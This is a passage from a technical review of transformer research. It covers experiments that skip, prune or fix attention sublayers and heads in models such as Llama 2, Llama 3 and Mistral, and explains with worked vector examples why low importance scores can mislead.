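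The arithmetic results are odd because replacing the earlier positions with random vectors in the last tenth of the network did little harm, yet skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance no matter which layer the skipping started at. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention in every layer because every token in a sum matters. But the model can hardly need detailed information from the earlier positions in the last layers if random vectors can replace them.

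The harm may instead come from losing the self-weight term, which skipping attention removes but noise leaves in place. This is plausible because He, Zhang and Yan found that removing attention to the current token severely damages other models. If so, skipping attention, which looked most like isolating the position from its context, did much of its harm by removing information from the position itself.

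### Dropping attention sublayers

Engineers who want smaller and faster models remove attention for a different reason. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, deleted whole attention sublayers, with the normalisation before them, and kept the residual connection and the MLP. They chose which ones to delete by comparing each sublayer's input $x$ with its output $y$, including the residual vector:

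$$\text{importance}=1-\cos(x,y)$$

A sublayer that barely changes the vector's direction gets a score near zero, and the lowest-scoring sublayers are removed first, without retraining. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points, over eight tasks for the Llama 2 models and four for Llama 3.

| Model | Nearly harmless removal | Half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 8 of 40 (−0.1) | −3.3 |
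| Llama-3-8B | 8 of 32 (−0.2) | −12.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 of 80 (−0.1) | −2.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 32 of 80 (+0.1) | −1.8 |

Removing MLPs lowered scores much more than removing attention sublayers. Mistral-7B scored 70.3 intact, 69.8 without eight of its attention sublayers, and 53.4 without eight of its MLPs. The effect of removing attention also varied between tasks. Removing half of Llama-3-8B's attention sublayers lowered its score from 82.2 to 71.2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, but from 65.5 to 38.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

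Later studies found similar limits. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B begin to lose accuracy after about 12 attention layers are removed. *GatePrune* (2025) uses only the model's weights to choose which layers to remove, and it removes 13 of 40 attention sublayers with about as little harm to the model as methods that use data.

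In the Llama and Mistral models, most of the removable sublayers are deep, which agrees with the experiments that cut context from some layer upward. The very last layers are an exception. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that the final layer of Llama 2 changes its input more than any other layer does, in both the 7B and 13B models.

The pattern does not hold for every model or task. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) lists the layers that two pruning methods would delete entirely, including their MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B these lie between layers 19 and 29, but in Qwen2.5-7B between layers 4 and 23. *SVD-Attention* (2026) simplifies attention layers by keeping only their strongest directions, and finds that which layers can be simplified with little loss depends on the task. In question-answering models, simplifying the right layers lowered scores by at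 most 1.75 points, while simplifying the same number of other layers lowered them by up to 50.

Removing attention layers can also change a model in ways that benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models. Accuracy often dropped little, but the models' confidence frequently became a worse guide to whether their answers were right. Standard methods for finding which input words led to a prediction also became less reliable.

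Some of the benchmarks could hardly have revealed a loss in accuracy. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, guessing would score about 50%. Llama 2 7B scored 49.4% when intact and 49.1% without eight attention layers. On a similar set of reviews, removing a single layer raised its accuracy from 62.3% to 78.0%.

*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of their earlier study, reports that attention layers look redundant even in randomly initialised models. Such models have not learned to gather context, so a low importance score alone doesn't show that a trained model has finished gathering it. He, Sun and colleagues attribute the redundancy partly to attention output vectors being short compared with the residual vector, a pattern Kobayashi and colleagues had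 measured in BERT.

### Fixed weights with changing values

Deleting an attention sublayer removes both the information from other positions and the mechanism that chooses where to look. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, separate the two. They give some heads attention weights that stay the same for every text, while the values still come from the actual text. Their static heads use the pattern

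$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\alpha_j+\rho_{i-j})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(\alpha_m+\rho_{i-m})}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is a preference for position $j$ and $\rho_{i-j}$ is a preference for tokens at a certain distance. The head no longer needs queries or keys.

This is a stronger restriction than fixing the attention weights to split an update. Those weights come from one prompt and change with the next. The stronger restriction also makes the split more informative, because the current token's query no longer affects what the head brings in.

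The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Halfway through training, they measured how much each head's attention pattern varied between texts, fixed the least variable heads to their average patterns, and continued training. With a quarter of the heads fixed, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 0.77% higher than in an ordinary model. In a model with a billion parameters, the increase was 0.51%.

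With half the heads changed, they also compared static heads with two alternatives, using the same amount of training text:

| Change to half the heads | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Make the least variable heads static | 2.5% |
| Remove the same heads | 3.0% |
| Make randomly chosen heads static | 3.6% |

The first two rows show that these heads still bring in something useful after they lose their input-dependent weights, but the difference is small. Another pruning method, which removes the heads with the least estimated effect on the loss, did better than static heads in some comparisons, so the heads that can work with fixed weights are not always the ones whose removal hurts the model least.

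The benefit was clearer on a task that required looking up values by their keys. After training on eight key-value pairs, the model with a quarter of its heads static answered 54.4% of questions correctly when there were 64 pairs, compared with 26.2% to 29.0% for ordinary and pruned models. So static heads can support retrieval from context, although the remaining heads still had input-dependent weights and may have performed the lookup.

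Making a quarter of the heads static after training raised perplexity by 8.2%, about ten times as much as doing so halfway through training. A trained model therefore relies on input-dependent weights that it could have learned to do without. Making fewer heads static does less harm. In Qwen3-4B, making 10% of them static without further training lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 points.

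The static heads in the 124-million-parameter model were mostly in early layers and spread their attention widely. They gave 19.0% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for other heads in the same layers. In the Llama and Mistral models, the sublayers that could be removed were mostly deep. Early layers may often need information from other positions without having to select those positions carefully, while many late layers can work without new information. This comparison is tentative because the models differ greatly in size.

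### Why a harmless cut does not mean a small transported part

Cutting off context at layer 25 may leave the answer unchanged, and the simplest explanation is that attention has already moved everything about France to the position of "is". In that case the answer still depended on context, and the later layers may go on adding long vectors that repeat what is already there.

*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) reports that 88% of attention in pretrained models computes predictable information. Any information the model could predict from the position's own vector would be a good candidate for removal, no matter how much of it attention brought in.

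Removing an attention sublayer also removes the self-weight term. If the own-position part of an update is $(0.5,0)$ and the transported part is $(-0.5,0)$, the two cancel and removing the sublayer has no effect, even though the transported part makes up half of their combined length.

The importance score has a similar limitation because it ignores vector length. Suppose the residual vector is $(2,0)$ and other positions add another $(2,0)$. The context-mixing ratio is 50%, but the direction hasn't changed, so the importance score is zero and the sublayer is among the first to be removed. With RMSNorm, the MLP that follows would receive the same input with or without the sublayer.

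Finally, most of these tests check only the model's final answer, which can stay the same even when the vector changes a lot. In the one-head example without its sink, the own-position part, including the residual vector, is $(2.25,0)$ and the context word adds $(0,1.5)$, so the context share is 40%. If the larger coordinate decides the answer, removing the context word doesn't change the answer, because 2.25 is larger than both 1.5 and 0.

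It is just as easy to make the opposite error and dismiss an update because its importance score is low. With the sink in place, the vector goes from $(2,0)$ to $(1.97,0.3)$, and the importance score is only about 0.01. Yet the context word supplies the entire second coordinate. If a later layer uses that coordinate to choose between "Paris" and "Rome", removing the update would change the answer.
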